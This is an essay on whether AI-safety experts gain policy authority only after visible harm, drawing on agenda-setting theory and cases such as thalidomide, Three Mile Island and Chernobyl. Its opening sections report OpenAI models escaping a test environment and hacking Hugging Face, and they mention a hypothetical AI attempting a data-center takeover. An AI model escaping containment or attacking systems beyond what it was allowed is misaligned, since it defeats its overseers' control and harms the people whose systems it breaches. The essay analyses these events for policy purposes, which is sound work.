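# Whether AI Experts Gain Influence Only After Visible Harm

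## The claim that experts gain influence only after visible harm

AI safety researchers have warned for years that advanced systems could act against the wishes of the people who run them, and that in the worst case the damage could be irreversible. By mid-2026 most governments had still not set mandatory safeguards against this. People who work on AI policy often explain this by saying that governments listen to such experts only after something has visibly gone wrong.

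On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face. The next day, in the Fortune article *OpenAI’s rogue hacking incident was a warning shot*, Kahn and Forlini (2026) asked whether this was a "Three Mile Island for AI", a reference to the 1979 accident at an American nuclear plant. They recalled that some AI security experts had expected it to take such an event to create enough public pressure to make policymakers act.

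If governments move only after harm, experts who press for early rules are wasting much of their effort and would do better to prepare proposals and wait. If the expectation is wrong, waiting wastes chances to prevent the harm. Even if harm creates public pressure and pressure makes governments act, as in the expectation Fortune reported, governments need not act on the experts' advice. A government in a hurry can also follow its own instincts or industry's proposals.

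### Three claims of rising strength

The weakest version of the claim is that after a damaging event, newspapers write more about the problem and legislators talk about it more. DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues (2021), in *During Disaster*, measured attention to infectious diseases from 1995 to 2020 by counting New York Times stories and entries in the Congressional Record, the transcript of what members of the US Congress say. If such counts stayed flat through a run of harmful events, that would be evidence against the claim. This would be surprising because, on DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues' reading of earlier research, most disasters bring at least some rise in negative coverage and official attention.

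A stronger claim is that expert authority follows harm, meaning that a government adopts what experts proposed or gives an expert body power to decide. Events that draw heavy attention without increasing experts' authority would count against this claim. DeLeo and colleagues cite school shootings, which draw attention but seldom lead to new policy. They think this is partly because rival camps on a bitterly contested issue flood the debate with their own account of the problem to crowd out everyone else's. A new law does not prove that experts gained authority, because many laws passed after disasters just send more money to existing institutions without a close look at whether the existing policy works.

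Harm can also bring a reaction that few experts asked for. *The United States Must Avoid AI’s Chernobyl Moment* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, argued that public backlash after Three Mile Island and Chernobyl derailed the nuclear industry, and that a single large AI disaster could likewise destroy public trust and stall innovation. An expert who wanted careful development would gain little from such a backlash.

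A few such cases would not refute the authority claim, because it describes a tendency. Testing it requires comparing how often experts gain authority after harm with how often they do in comparable fields where nothing has gone wrong. A list of disasters that led to reforms cannot settle this, because it omits disasters that led to no reform and reforms that came without a disaster.

The strongest version of the claim is that experts never gain authority without harm. One clear case of a government giving experts authority before the harm they feared had happened is enough to refute this as a general law. Some people in AI do make claims this strong. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told the Indian broadcaster NDTV in early 2026 that only a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl could jolt world leaders into action on AI safety. He attributes a similar view to the head of an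 AI company. According to Gardels's account of the conversation in *AI Has Entered The ‘Loss Of Control’ Transition*, this executive does not expect governments to step in before such a disaster. The executive regards it as the best case, because the alternative is that governments stay out and a larger, perhaps irreversible catastrophe comes later. This second-hand report of an unnamed person's forecast is decent evidence of what some insiders believe, but very little evidence of how governments behave.

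The claim is weaker in the scholarly literature on expert influence. Haas (1992) wrote in *Introduction*, the opening essay of a collection on how experts shape international policy, that it "often takes a crisis or shock" to break officials' habits and send them looking for expert help. His "often" allows for exceptions, and he added that the experts' own information can be the shock, when a scientific advance or a report makes the news and gets the attention of the public and policymakers at the same time. If he is right, a finding can sometimes give experts influence before anyone is harmed.

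The "never" claim is testable only if the definition of harm stays fixed. In November 2026, after the Hugging Face breach had done some harm, Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI, was still warning of an AI "Chernobyl" to come, in an interview with Kennedy (2026), *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*. That is reasonable, since the breach was nowhere near Chernobyl in scale. But if someone explains every failure to act by saying the harm was too small, and every early action by pointing to some older accident, no evidence could count against the claim. "Harm" therefore has to mean damage from the hazard in question that the public knew about before the government acted, which excludes accidents with other technologies and alarming laboratory results.

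### Four levels of influence

"Influence" can mean anything from a seat at a hearing to a veto over a product, so it helps to separate four levels.

- Officials hear experts. Russell testified at a congressional hearing on AI oversight in July 2023.
- Officials consult experts, which means that they weigh the experts' ideas and keep the decision for themselves. In July 2026 the White House was reportedly reviewing a proposal for an industry standards body, similar to one that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had floated.
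- A government adopts the experts' proposal. Scientists who studied the ozone layer helped to identify specific policies for governments to adopt, both at home and jointly.
- A government gives experts power to decide. The US Food and Drug Administration, with its staff of scientists, can refuse to let a new drug go on sale.

"Expert authority" refers to adoption and the power to decide. An executive order that President Trump issued in June 2026 gave government testers no power to decide whether an AI model could be released. According to Kahn and Forlini, it invited companies to let the government test their models for 30 days before release, but expressly did not authorize any mandatory licensing.

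Consultation is the easiest level to misread. Haas points out that officials sometimes ask for advice to justify a policy they have already chosen, and that they can blame the advisers if it goes badly. They can also use expert information as a reason to wait and see. So a burst of advisory panels after an incident is, by itself, weak evidence that experts have gained influence. But he thinks experts whom officials consult for political cover sometimes steer the policy in a direction the officials had not planned.

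Whether harm gives experts more than a consulting role depends partly on why leaders defer to anyone. Haas describes two schools of thought. Organization theorists expect leaders to look for information after a shock and defer to whoever offers credible technical advice. Writers in the political tradition expect leaders to defer only to advice that serves their existing goals and helps them build coalitions. If the organization theorists are right, a serious AI incident should help credible safety researchers more or less whatever they recommend. If the political writers are right, it should help researchers whose recommendations already suit the government, while the others will be consulted but have little influence.

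Haas thinks the political view still leaves room for expert influence. Right after a shock, leaders may not know who their allies will be or which course is in their interest, and the usual procedures may have broken down. Experts can then tell leaders what their interests are. Any authority that leaders delegate to experts at that point may also outlast the crisis, which is a good reason to care more about delegated power than about a month of hearings.

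It is also unclear who counts as an expert. Haas defines an "epistemic community" as a network of professionals with recognized expertise who share values, beliefs about causes, standards of evidence and a policy project. In his account, such a network differs from an interest group because its members would withdraw from the policy debate if new evidence undermined their beliefs about causes. AI does not fit this definition neatly. Some of the loudest warnings come from the companies that build the systems, and Kahn and Forlini report that many people see these warnings as a kind of marketing. David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief adviser on AI, accused the AI company Anthropic of using fear to capture its own regulators. Hassabis is both an expert and the head of a company that his proposed standards body would oversee. If the White House created a body like the one he proposed, that would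 be weak evidence for expert authority, because ordinary lobbying could have produced the same result.

### Focusing events, warning shots and near misses

Political scientists call the kind of event that is supposed to give experts influence a "potential focusing event." Thomas Birkland gave the standard five-part definition in 1997, and DeLeo and colleagues, including Birkland, restate it.

The event must be sudden, which gives nobody time to prepare and lets the people responsible blame chance rather than human failure by saying that they could not have seen it coming. It must be relatively rare, because people get used to damage that recurs every week. It must do harm or reveal the possibility of future harm, so an event with no victims can qualify. The actual or possible harm must fall on a definable area or community of interest, which gives an identifiable group a reason to demand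 a remedy. Finally, policymakers and the public must learn of the event at virtually the same time, so officials cannot settle on a response in private before they face questions.

DeLeo and colleagues argue that COVID-19 fails several of these conditions because it was a slow, long crisis that experts had anticipated, and it was not confined to one area. It still profoundly changed what Congress and the news media discussed, so a problem can draw attention without a focusing event.

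The condition that people learn of a failure at the same time is the one that fits AI poorly. Hugging Face published its account of the attack on 16 July 2026, and OpenAI disclosed its own models' role on 21 July. When a failure starts inside a company's test environment, the company may know first and choose when to speak. Officials and the public will learn of some AI incidents late or in pieces, and those incidents may have less effect as a result.

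The word "potential" in Birkland's definition also matters because nobody can tell beforehand how much attention an event will attract, and many disasters never lead governments to consider changing policy. The Exxon Valdez oil spill of 1989 did change policy, ending a long deadlock in Congress and leading to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. Because the definition does not require any particular response, one can sensibly ask how often such events change policy.

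This is harder to do with "warning shot", the term AI writers prefer. *What is a "warning shot"?*, an explainer on AI safety, traces the term's first use in the AI safety literature to *What failure looks like* (2019), an online essay by the prominent alignment researcher Paul Christiano. Christiano wrote that people might be unable to respond until a clear warning shot arrived, and that if they were good at catching small failures early, they might never get a medium-sized one. In the comments, he added that if people do fail to control AI, he thought they would most likely first manage to avoid the most overt failures, such as systems that kill people. On this view, competent engineering prevents visible accidents but may leave the deeper problem unsolved.

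The explainer defines a warning shot as an event caused by AI that greatly increases concern about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of something comparably final. By this definition, an incident that leaves everyone unmoved is not a warning shot, so nobody can be sure an incident was one on the day it happens. Peter Wallich, who used to work at the UK government's AI Security Institute, told Kahn and Forlini that he considered the Hugging Face breach "a clear warning shot". This is best read as a statement of how seriously he thought people should take it, since it was still unknown whether they would.

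A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. *It's going to take a catastrophic event for AI safety* (Cuthbertson, 2025) opens with a famous one. On the night of 26 September 1983, a computer error set off an alarm that American missiles were approaching, and Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer on duty, judged it to be false. This was a very near miss, but it was not a focusing event, because the Soviet authorities kept it quiet and the public heard of it only in the 1990s. A near miss can also be a warning shot if people hear about it and become more worried. The explainer's example is an AI system that tries to take over a data center and fails before it does significant harm.

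### When the harm would be irreversible

For most hazards, the losses are serious but bearable when governments act only after harm. People die in the first accident, and the rules that follow protect others from the next one. Experts who warn of an irreversible catastrophe cannot accept waiting for harm, because the event that would prove them right may leave nobody able to act.

In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would either wipe out intelligent life that began on Earth or permanently and drastically cut short its potential. He wrote that such risks leave no room for trial and error, and that the usual reactive approach of watching what happens, limiting the damage and learning is "unworkable". He argued that they require foresight and a willingness to take decisive preventive action and bear its costs. He doubted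 that people would find this easy, because human attitudes to danger grew out of experience with things like epidemics, wars and industrial accidents such as Chernobyl, and people may not take a threat seriously enough when they have never seen anything like it.

Bostrom's argument is about the final catastrophe, and it does not rule out learning from smaller accidents on the way. For a smaller accident to serve as a warning shot, it must come first, and people must see it as a sign of the larger harm. Whether AI will supply such a warning in time is disputed. Computer Weekly's *AI safety cannot wait for a ‘Chernobyl moment’, experts warn* reports that speakers at a technology summit in Singapore urged governments and companies to build in safety and accountability before a major disaster.

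Foresight has a poor record of preventing harm, though. Bostrom notes that people predicted the nuclear arms race between the United States and the Soviet Union, but it happened anyway. And experts who do persuade a government in time may never be able to show that they were right. Before the first atomic test, some people worried that the explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. We now know this was physically impossible, but Bostrom still counts it as a real risk at the time, because people have to base decisions on the best estimate available when they make them. If the planners had called off the test, the people who raised the alarm would have had no event to point to as evidence.

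## How theories of agenda setting explain the effect of sudden events

Experts who persuade a government to act before a disaster happens have to do so without one to point to. Political scientists have several theories of agenda setting, the process by which some problems get a government's attention and others do not. Most of these theories imply that a sudden, visible disaster draws attention to a problem, but they offer much less reason to expect that it gives experts authority.

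### Kingdon's three streams

Most of this research starts from *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), by the American political scientist John Kingdon. He interviewed people who worked on health care and transport policy and asked why officials attend to one subject at a given time and not to another. His answer drew partly on the "garbage can" model of organizations, in which people drift in and out of decisions, nobody fully understands what the organization's methods achieve, and problems do not lead neatly to solutions. Kingdon described three streams of activity that run largely independently.

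The problem stream contains the conditions that compete for officials' attention. Officials learn about these conditions from indicators such as crime or unemployment figures, from feedback on existing programs, and from focusing events. The policy stream contains proposals, which specialists inside and outside government develop and revise. According to Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026), the strongest proposals are well thought out, technically workable and easy to implement. The politics stream includes which party holds power, what interest groups want, and the "national mood", meaning what elected officials believe the public wants.

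A proposal often exists before the problem it ends up solving. The University of Utah's *Garbage Can As a Model of Policy Making* quotes Kingdon's remark that people produce and debate solutions partly out of self-interest, for example to keep a job or expand their unit. Policy entrepreneurs then have to connect the solution to a problem. *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, by DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, describes them as putting time, energy and resources into showing officials that a current problem calls for their preferred solution. Kingdon called this "coupling", and it requires an open policy window.

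An accident immediately changes the problem stream. It may also shift the national mood, but it does not produce a draft bill or change who controls the legislature. If nobody has a workable proposal, specialists have to start on one while attention is already high, and they work slowly. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) contrast the speed of agenda setting in the United States with the slow production of solutions, and they think most windows for major change close before anyone can use them.

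Kingdon wrote that a focusing event needs an "accompaniment". Birkland (2019) explains in *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* that Kingdon meant the event draws on ideas already present in the problem and policy streams. For example, within weeks of the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress passed the Patriot Act, a bundle of criminal justice measures, many of which the political right had wanted for years. The commission that investigated the attacks began work more than a year after them and reported in 2004, when the new law and a new Department of Homeland Security were already in place. Someone with a draft ready can therefore prevail over an expert who understands the failure much better but has no draft.

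### How an event becomes an argument for change

Kingdon used "focusing event" broadly, to include a symbol that catches on or an official's personal experience. Thomas Birkland narrowed the term to sudden, harmful events that everyone learns of at the same time, which made it possible to describe how an event affects politics.

The public learns of a sudden event when officials do, so officials cannot settle on a reassuring version first. If the event is dramatic, with vivid pictures and sympathetic victims, journalists cover it heavily, and most of the coverage is negative. Groups that already wanted change present the event as proof that policy has failed, and argue that their proposal would have prevented it or reduced the harm. Defenders of the existing policy try to contain the debate and slow it down until people start thinking about costs. After school shootings, for instance, the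 National Rifle Association and its allies object to "exploiting" a tragedy and to making laws in haste.

Pictures accounted for much of the influence of the 1989 Exxon Valdez oil spill. Television showed oil-covered wildlife in what viewers thought of as pristine Alaskan wilderness. Birkland suspects that the spill might have had less influence twenty years earlier, when broadcasters could not send such images across the country as easily. A spill in an industrial area might have looked like one more in a long series. After the accident, environmental groups testified in Congress more often and named particular spills. Oil industry representatives testified less often, and when they did, they spoke about oil spills in general.

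Harm is also more likely to become a focusing event when it happens all at once. Flying is safer than driving, but aviation produces focusing events more readily because a plane crash kills many people in one place, while car accidents kill a few at a time on thousands of roads.

### When the harm is hard to see

The Three Mile Island accident produced no images like those of the Exxon Valdez oil spill. Some of the fuel in one reactor melted, but the accident did no visible damage and by all accounts killed nobody. The nuclear industry was much more willing to discuss it before Congress than the oil industry was to discuss the Exxon Valdez. Its representatives could argue that the backup systems had worked and the safety design had therefore succeeded. Birkland thinks they could argue this because the damage was ambiguous and nuclear policy was already polarized.

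A failure inside a computer system will usually look more like Three Mile Island than like an oil spill, because stolen passwords and altered files give television little to show. The company that ran the system may also be the first to describe what happened. If its staff stopped the system in time, the company can call this proof that the safeguards work, as the nuclear industry did after Three Mile Island. If Birkland's reasoning applies to AI, an incident that alarms specialists may have little political effect unless it causes damage people can see, such as a closed hospital or a city without power. This is an extrapolation from spills, shootings and reactor accidents, so it deserves only moderate confidence.

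Small losses spread over millions of users should do even worse, for the same reason that car accidents do. But incidents can add up if they come close together. All the mentions of aviation accidents in Kingdon's transport interviews came in 1979, the year a DC-10 crashed in Chicago and soon after a midair collision over San Diego in late 1978. People can dismiss one accident as a fluke more easily than two. DeLeo and colleagues cite research by Kristin O'Donovan, who found that policy windows tend to open after accumulated experience with a problem rather than after a single event. A run of moderate computer failures within a few months might therefore have more effect than we would expect from any one of them.

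### Long stability, sudden change and fading attention

Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones tried to explain why policy in a field often stays the same for decades and then changes fast, a pattern they call "punctuated equilibrium". In their account, a small group of officials, legislators and firms can hold a "policy monopoly", running a field for years with little interference, as long as the public views the field favorably. When attention rises, it usually turns negative, more politicians get involved, and the monopoly can break down.

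American nuclear power is one of Baumgartner and Jones's cases. The Atomic Energy Commission, whose job included promoting the technology, and a single joint committee of Congress once controlled the field. By the mid-1970s, nuclear power was seen as risky rather than as a source of cheap, safe and abundant energy. Several congressional committees took over, along with a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission that had more of a duty to regulate and less of a duty to promote. In a passage Birkland quotes, Baumgartner and Jones judged that by 1974, five years before the Three Mile Island accident, the civilian nuclear option was "for all practical purposes, dead."

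This means that backlash after Three Mile Island and Chernobyl is at best an incomplete explanation for the nuclear industry's decline in the United States, although CNAS repeated that familiar account. If Baumgartner and Jones are right, a "Three Mile Island for AI" would be more likely to speed up a change already under way than to start one. Their case is weaker evidence about expert authority, because a bad public image can bring down a policy monopoly without putting safety experts in charge of what replaces it. *Focusing events, policy dictators and the dynamics of reform* (2011) also noted that researchers had applied the approach overwhelmingly to the United States and had done little work on parliamentary systems.

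Attention also fades. In 1972 Anthony Downs described an "issue-attention cycle" in which the public discovers a problem, becomes alarmed, and then loses interest as the costs of solving it become clear. Defenders of current policy can therefore resist change simply by waiting. Birkland expects the number of proposals to jump right after an event and then shrink as the pressure eases and people realize that some ideas are unconstitutional or politically hopeless.

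Birkland is less pessimistic than Downs about what remains after public attention fades. DeLeo and colleagues cite September 11, which changed aviation security worldwide, as an event with lasting institutional effects.

In a 2009 article on what they call "crisis exploitation", Arjen Boin, Paul 't Hart and Allan McConnell describe how officeholders and their critics compete to interpret a disaster. One side may call it an unlucky incident, or a threat to a basically sound system, while the other treats it as proof that the system was deeply flawed. They also fight over who is to blame, and the result can decide the future of the policy and the careers of those responsible for it. An expert's explanation of the disaster becomes part of this contest whether or not the expert wants it to. A minister who is fighting to keep a job has a strong reason to prefer whichever explanation puts the blame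 elsewhere.

### Why uncertain leaders turn to experts

In the theories so far, experts mostly supply proposals for others to use. Peter Haas gives them a stronger position, because leaders who do not understand a problem may not know where their own interests lie. In his account, they need experts to explain how a physical or social process works and what is likely to follow from each course of action. Raw data and guesses about rival governments' intentions will not help them much. So leaders ask specialists for advice and sometimes delegate responsibility to them. If members of an expert network then gain power inside government departments and international secretariats, their influence becomes part of the institution.

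The best theoretical support for the idea that harm gives experts authority is that a shock exposes what leaders do not know and increases their need for advice. This effect could be strong after an AI failure, because few ministers could work out for themselves why a model had behaved as it did.

But Haas allows that a scientific finding, rather than harm, can be the shock that creates uncertainty. One of his examples is the hypothesized threat to the ozone layer, which is invisible and miles above the ground, so scientists had to explain to governments that there might be a problem.

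The theory also requires a network of experts that leaders can turn to. Haas expects such networks to form and grow as demand for their knowledge rises. That may be too slow after an accident, because experts need time to develop shared beliefs about causes and a common policy project, and the window may close within months. If experts disagree about why a system failed, leaders can pick the explanation they like best and use it in the dispute over blame. Experts who want to benefit from a shock therefore have to do much of their organizing before it.

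Power also limits experts' influence. G. John Ikenberry studied the economists who helped plan the Anglo-American economic settlement after the Second World War. Haas concludes from this case that the experts could agree only in areas removed from political conflict. Frontier AI is hardly such an area, since it involves rich companies and rival governments.

It is unclear how often experts gain influence in this way. Haas and his fellow contributors compared countries where expert communities were active with countries where they were not, and they followed policymakers' beliefs over time. But Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, complained that most of the research still focused narrowly on groups of scientists and relied on single case studies. Such studies can show that a mechanism exists, but they give little idea of how common it is.

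In *Who Is a Stream?*, Mukherjee and Howlett (2015) connect Haas's epistemic communities of experts to Kingdon's streams. They argue that these communities mainly define the problem. Solutions come from "instrument constituencies", groups that promote a particular policy tool, such as emissions trading, regardless of the problem. Political alliances called advocacy coalitions then fight over which definition and which tool the government adopts. The same people can belong to more than one of these groups, but need not. AI safety researchers could therefore convince everyone that the danger is real, and a government could still adopt a tool that another group had been promoting for years.

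### Two objections: ambiguous events and slow crises

Birkland's early work implied that an event makes the causes of a problem clearer and so narrows the debate to a few sensible remedies. In his 2019 conference paper, he rejected this view as too mechanical, because more attention does not necessarily reduce ambiguity. In a field that has seen many accidents, specialists may learn little from another one. Clarity can even hinder agreement, because some vagueness gives opponents room to compromise. Without that vagueness, defenders of the status quo may resist change more strongly.

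He used September 11 to show that even an event with an exact time and place can be interpreted in many ways. The hijackers carried weapons past airport checkpoints and broke into cockpits whose doors did not lock. Specialists had long known about both weaknesses, and Congress addressed them after the attacks. But other people also used the attacks to promote measures they favored, from better bomb detectors to tighter controls on airport employees, so the attacks widened the aviation security debate as much as they focused it. The response partly supports the claim that experts gain authority after harm, although the government also adopted many other measures, and nothing in the process reliably identified the best diagnosis.

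After the Columbine school shooting of 1999, people variously blamed easy access to guns, violent entertainment, careless parents and a lack of religion. Congress responded with harsher penalties and money for school security and violence prevention. Birkland attributes this response largely to the limits on what Congress could do. The federal government does not run schools, the Constitution protects films and music, and the gun lobby could block effective gun control. Even after a terrible event, experts will probably not get a remedy adopted if the government lacks the legal power or political ability to enact it.

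Slow crises pose a different difficulty. COVID-19, for example, took over the agenda without being a focusing event. DeLeo and colleagues suggest that events and indicators belong on one continuum, and that people begin to treat cases as a single event if they mount quickly enough. They sort outbreaks by how fast cases build up and how long the problem lasts.

| Build-up of cases | Duration | Example | What they expect from US policymakers |
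| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slow | Short | Most Ebola outbreaks of the 1990s and 2000s | Little attention |
| Slow | Long | Avian influenza | Time to prepare before the hazard grows |
| Fast | Short | SARS in 2003 | High attention that fades, with minor adjustments |
| Fast | Long | COVID-19 | Several policy windows and a great deal of relief spending |

The avian influenza case suggests that governments don't always wait for visible damage. The virus never infected more than 120 people in a year, but American policymakers reviewed how they organize for health emergencies and who is liable for vaccines. In DeLeo and colleagues' statistical model, rises in avian influenza cases were associated with significantly more discussion in Congress but not with significantly more stories in the New York Times. The reverse was true for the 2014 Ebola epidemic, so legislators' and newspapers' attention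 evidently doesn't always rise together.

The US response to COVID-19 also showed that a government can respond to a crisis extensively without learning much from it. Congress enacted eleven related laws between March and the third quarter of 2020, including a relief package of about $2 trillion. DeLeo and colleagues found that these laws addressed the pandemic's immediate effects but did not change institutions to prevent the next one. They wrote during the crisis, so their finding covers only the first months. It still fits Kingdon's account, since public health experts had wide attention while legislators were busy with relief.

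Critics have long complained that researchers use Kingdon's terms loosely. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis found 3,459 English-language journal articles from 2014 to 2022 that cited the framework, but only 334 explicitly applied it. Many scholars evidently find the streams convenient for describing what happened, but this does not show that the theory can forecast what will happen next.

### What this implies for attention and for authority

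The theories predict fairly definitely that attention will rise quickly after harm that is sudden, visible, concentrated and hard to dispute, then start to fall once people see what a remedy would cost. Harm that only specialists can detect should attract less attention. Fast-growing crises can also take over the agenda without a single dramatic event.

Authority depends much more on conditions before the event. Experts have a good chance of gaining it if they broadly agree about the cause, have a workable proposal within the government's powers, and have political allies who can get it adopted. Without these, an event will probably bring them only invitations to speak and perhaps a place on a commission. Harm is not strictly necessary in any of the theories. Kingdon thought a worsening indicator could open a policy window, and Haas thought uncertainty about a technical problem could lead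 governments to ask experts for advice.

If these theories are right, laws passed soon after a disaster should consist mostly of measures proposed before it, and experts who were divided or had no proposal should rarely gain new powers. Several clear cases of unprepared experts quickly gaining the power to decide would count against the theories and in favor of the simpler view that harm by itself makes governments defer to experts.

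## Case histories of expert proposals adopted after a disaster

In the best-known cases where a disaster gave experts influence, most of what governments adopted already existed as a bill, a set of guidelines or a commission's recommendation. The experts ended up with very different amounts of power, though, and one regulator lost power within weeks of an event that seemed to prove her right.

### Thalidomide and the 1962 drug law

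Thalidomide was a West German sedative that seemed almost impossible to overdose on, and by the late 1950s doctors in dozens of countries were giving it to pregnant women for morning sickness. In September 1960 an American company applied to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell it. The agency's historian, John Swann, tells the story in the FDA's *50th Anniversary of the Kefauver-Harris Drug Amendments of 1962*. The application went to Frances Kelsey, a physician and pharmacologist who had just joined the agency. She thought the evidence was closer to testimonials than clinical research, and sent the application back as incomplete. The company complained to her superiors, who supported her. Kelsey had studied how drugs pass from mother to fetus during the Second World War, so when a British medical journal reported that thalidomide could damage nerves, she also asked for evidence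 that it was safe in pregnancy.

Late in 1961, a pediatrician in Germany and an obstetrician in Australia independently linked thalidomide to babies born with missing or shortened limbs. There were 8,000 to 10,000 such cases worldwide. Kelsey had not predicted these defects, but her demand for better evidence had kept the drug off the American market.

Senator Estes Kefauver of Tennessee began investigating the drug industry in 1959, mainly because of its prices. During his hearings, a former company executive said that some products on sale did not work. In 1961 Kefauver introduced a bill that dealt with prices and gave the FDA more control over drug testing. Drug companies, the American Medical Association and many medical researchers opposed it, and at first the White House did not support it.

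Kefauver's drug bill became law only after thalidomide made the front page in the United States, months after the birth defects were first reported. The German findings became public in November 1961. In the spring of 1962, Helen Taussig, a pediatric cardiologist at Johns Hopkins who had seen affected children in Europe, described them to the FDA and then to Congress, but the press ran only a couple of reports. In July, Kefauver's staff leaked the story to the Washington Post, which reported Kelsey's refusal to approve the drug on its front page. Kefauver later said that his bill had been losing momentum, according to *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*. President Kennedy signed it in October. Thalidomide was not a focusing event in the strict sense, because specialists had known of the danger for months before most of the public did.

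The public also learned that the company had already given the drug to about 20,000 Americans in what it called a clinical trial. *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide* reports that at least 207 of them were pregnant, while the FDA historian puts the number at more than 600. He counts about 17 affected American babies, roughly ten of them from this trial.

The drug experts reached the highest level of influence, the power to decide. Kelsey already had some of that power because Congress had required proof of safety in 1938, after a liquid medicine made with a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 people. The 1962 law also required proof that a drug worked, and it gave the FDA closer control of clinical trials and authority over prescription drug advertising. The agency approved an average of 46.2 new single drugs a year before the law and 15.7 a year in the decade after. Other things may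 have contributed to this drop, but it suggests that the new power was real.

The disaster helped the parts of Kefauver's proposal that would have prevented it, but did little for the rest, including the price measures that had been his main interest. *Orphans in the Market* recounts how Congress removed most of the provisions meant to increase price competition before it passed the bill.

The political scientist Daniel Carpenter gives most of the credit for America's drug laws to the FDA and its allies in Congress, rather than to catastrophe itself. He makes this case in *Reputation and Power*, a history of the FDA that a former agency employee reviewed in the magazine Asterisk. The agency and its allies had wanted stronger laws before both disasters, and they shaped how the public understood them. The 1937 poisonings at first got little coverage, and most of the victims were African American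 men. Public sympathy grew only when a government report highlighted the death of a young white girl. The FDA had helped draft the 1962 reform bill, and the timing of the leak was deliberate.

Carpenter is right that the harm from thalidomide was not enough to pass Kefauver's drug bill. But preparation alone was not enough either. The bill was failing before Kefauver's staff leaked the thalidomide story, and without a real tragedy they would have had no story to leak.

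The response to thalidomide in different countries suggests that the amount of harm does not determine how fast a government acts. The drug was on general sale in Britain and injured far more children there than in the United States. Britain responded with the Medicines Act of 1968, which did not take effect until 1971, according to *A historical argument for regulatory failure in the case of Primodos*. West Germany had the most victims of any country and passed its comprehensive drug law only in 1976. The United States, which had largely escaped the harm, acted first because it already had a drug regulator with a good reputation and a bill before Congress.

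### Three Mile Island

Before the Three Mile Island accident, engineers had warned of the kind of failure that caused it, but their warnings stayed inside the industry. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, whose reactor, like Three Mile Island's, was made by Babcock & Wilcox. A senior engineer at the company asked for clearer instructions to operators 13 months before the accident. Acting on his warning could have prevented the accident, but nobody did. An engineer at another utility raised a similar concern in April 1978, and Babcock & Wilcox took nine months to reply.

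On 28 March 1979 a valve of the same kind stuck open at Three Mile Island, the operators misunderstood what was happening, and part of the reactor core melted. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* describes the radioactive releases as small, with no detectable health effects. Even so, about 140,000 people left the area.

After the Three Mile Island nuclear accident in March 1979, President Carter appointed a commission under John Kemeny, a mathematician and the president of Dartmouth College, which reported that October. Regulators made sweeping changes to operator training, emergency planning, radiation protection and control room design. The experts reached the third level of influence, since the government adopted much of what they proposed.

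The Kemeny commission failed to get its main proposal about who should hold power, which was to replace the five members of the NRC with a single administrator. Carter responded to its report in December 1979, and in March 1980 he sent Congress a milder plan that clarified the chairman's duties as principal executive officer, according to the White House's *Reorganization Plan for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1980). His amendments that May moved a little further from Kemeny's idea by giving the commissioners a say in four more senior appointments. Carter (1980) told Congress that he wanted stronger management "while preserving the advantages of the Commission form".

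The nuclear industry acted faster than the government. Its executives began discussing a joint safety body within weeks of the accident, and in December 1979 they set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. Its staff inspect plants, write standards and show member companies how they compare with one another. The institute has no legal power to close a plant, so it relies on pressure from other companies, which would all suffer if one had another accident. It gave experienced engineers a good deal of practical influence, but the industry that paid for it kept control.

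Other governments sent observers and reviewed their own rules. They did not negotiate a treaty, because no radiation had reached them and the United States could fix the failures by itself.

### Chernobyl and Fukushima

The Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986. Two days later, workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the fallout, before the Soviet government had told anyone abroad about the accident. Neighboring states had been exposed to radiation without warning, and no treaty had required the Soviet Union to warn them.

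The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that promotes and monitors civilian nuclear power, had been working on this problem for more than twenty years. Its review of nuclear treaties, Watanabe's *Multilateral conventions*, lists a 1963 agreement with the Nordic countries on emergency help and a set of model agreements that the agency circulated in 1967. According to the IAEA's *Guidelines for Mutual Emergency Assistance Arrangements in Connection with a Nuclear Accident* (1984), the agency's governing board asked for a new group of experts in February 1982, which led to the guidelines on assistance. A second set, on what countries should report and when, followed in 1985, and both sets were voluntary.

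After the Chernobyl accident, the IAEA moved quickly. On 21 May 1986 its board ordered the drafting of two treaties, according to the agency's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986). Experts from 62 countries finished the drafts by mid-August, within five weeks of starting. Member states adopted both on 26 September, five months after the explosion. The treaty on early notification came into force a month later, and the one on assistance in February 1987.

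This was very quick by the agency's standards. Its treaty on protecting nuclear material from theft grew out of recommendations from 1972, but governments didn't adopt it until 1979, and it came into force only in 1987. Chernobyl probably shortened the process by several years, and the guidelines shortened it more, since the drafters mostly had to turn an existing voluntary text into a binding one.

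The treaties were also modest. *Nuclear Power Safety*, a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, points out that they do not cover operating reactors safely or preventing accidents. Countries promised to tell their neighbors about a disaster and to help with the consequences. The IAEA became a channel for information and assistance, but it could not inspect a reactor against its owner's wishes or shut it down. The experts' proposal was adopted, but they did not gain the power to decide. A treaty on preventing accidents, the Convention on Nuclear Safety, did not come until 1994.

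Fukushima received the same top rating on the international scale of nuclear accidents. In 2009 Yukinobu Okamura, a Japanese earthquake specialist, had told a government panel that the plant's safety review took too little account of a huge tsunami that struck the region in 869. The owner did not raise the plant's defenses, and on 11 March 2011 a tsunami flooded the reactors' backup power equipment. Six months later the IAEA's members endorsed a non-binding action plan. Switzerland later proposed stronger safety obligations for new and existing reactors, but governments at a 2015 conference settled for a declaration that was also non-binding.

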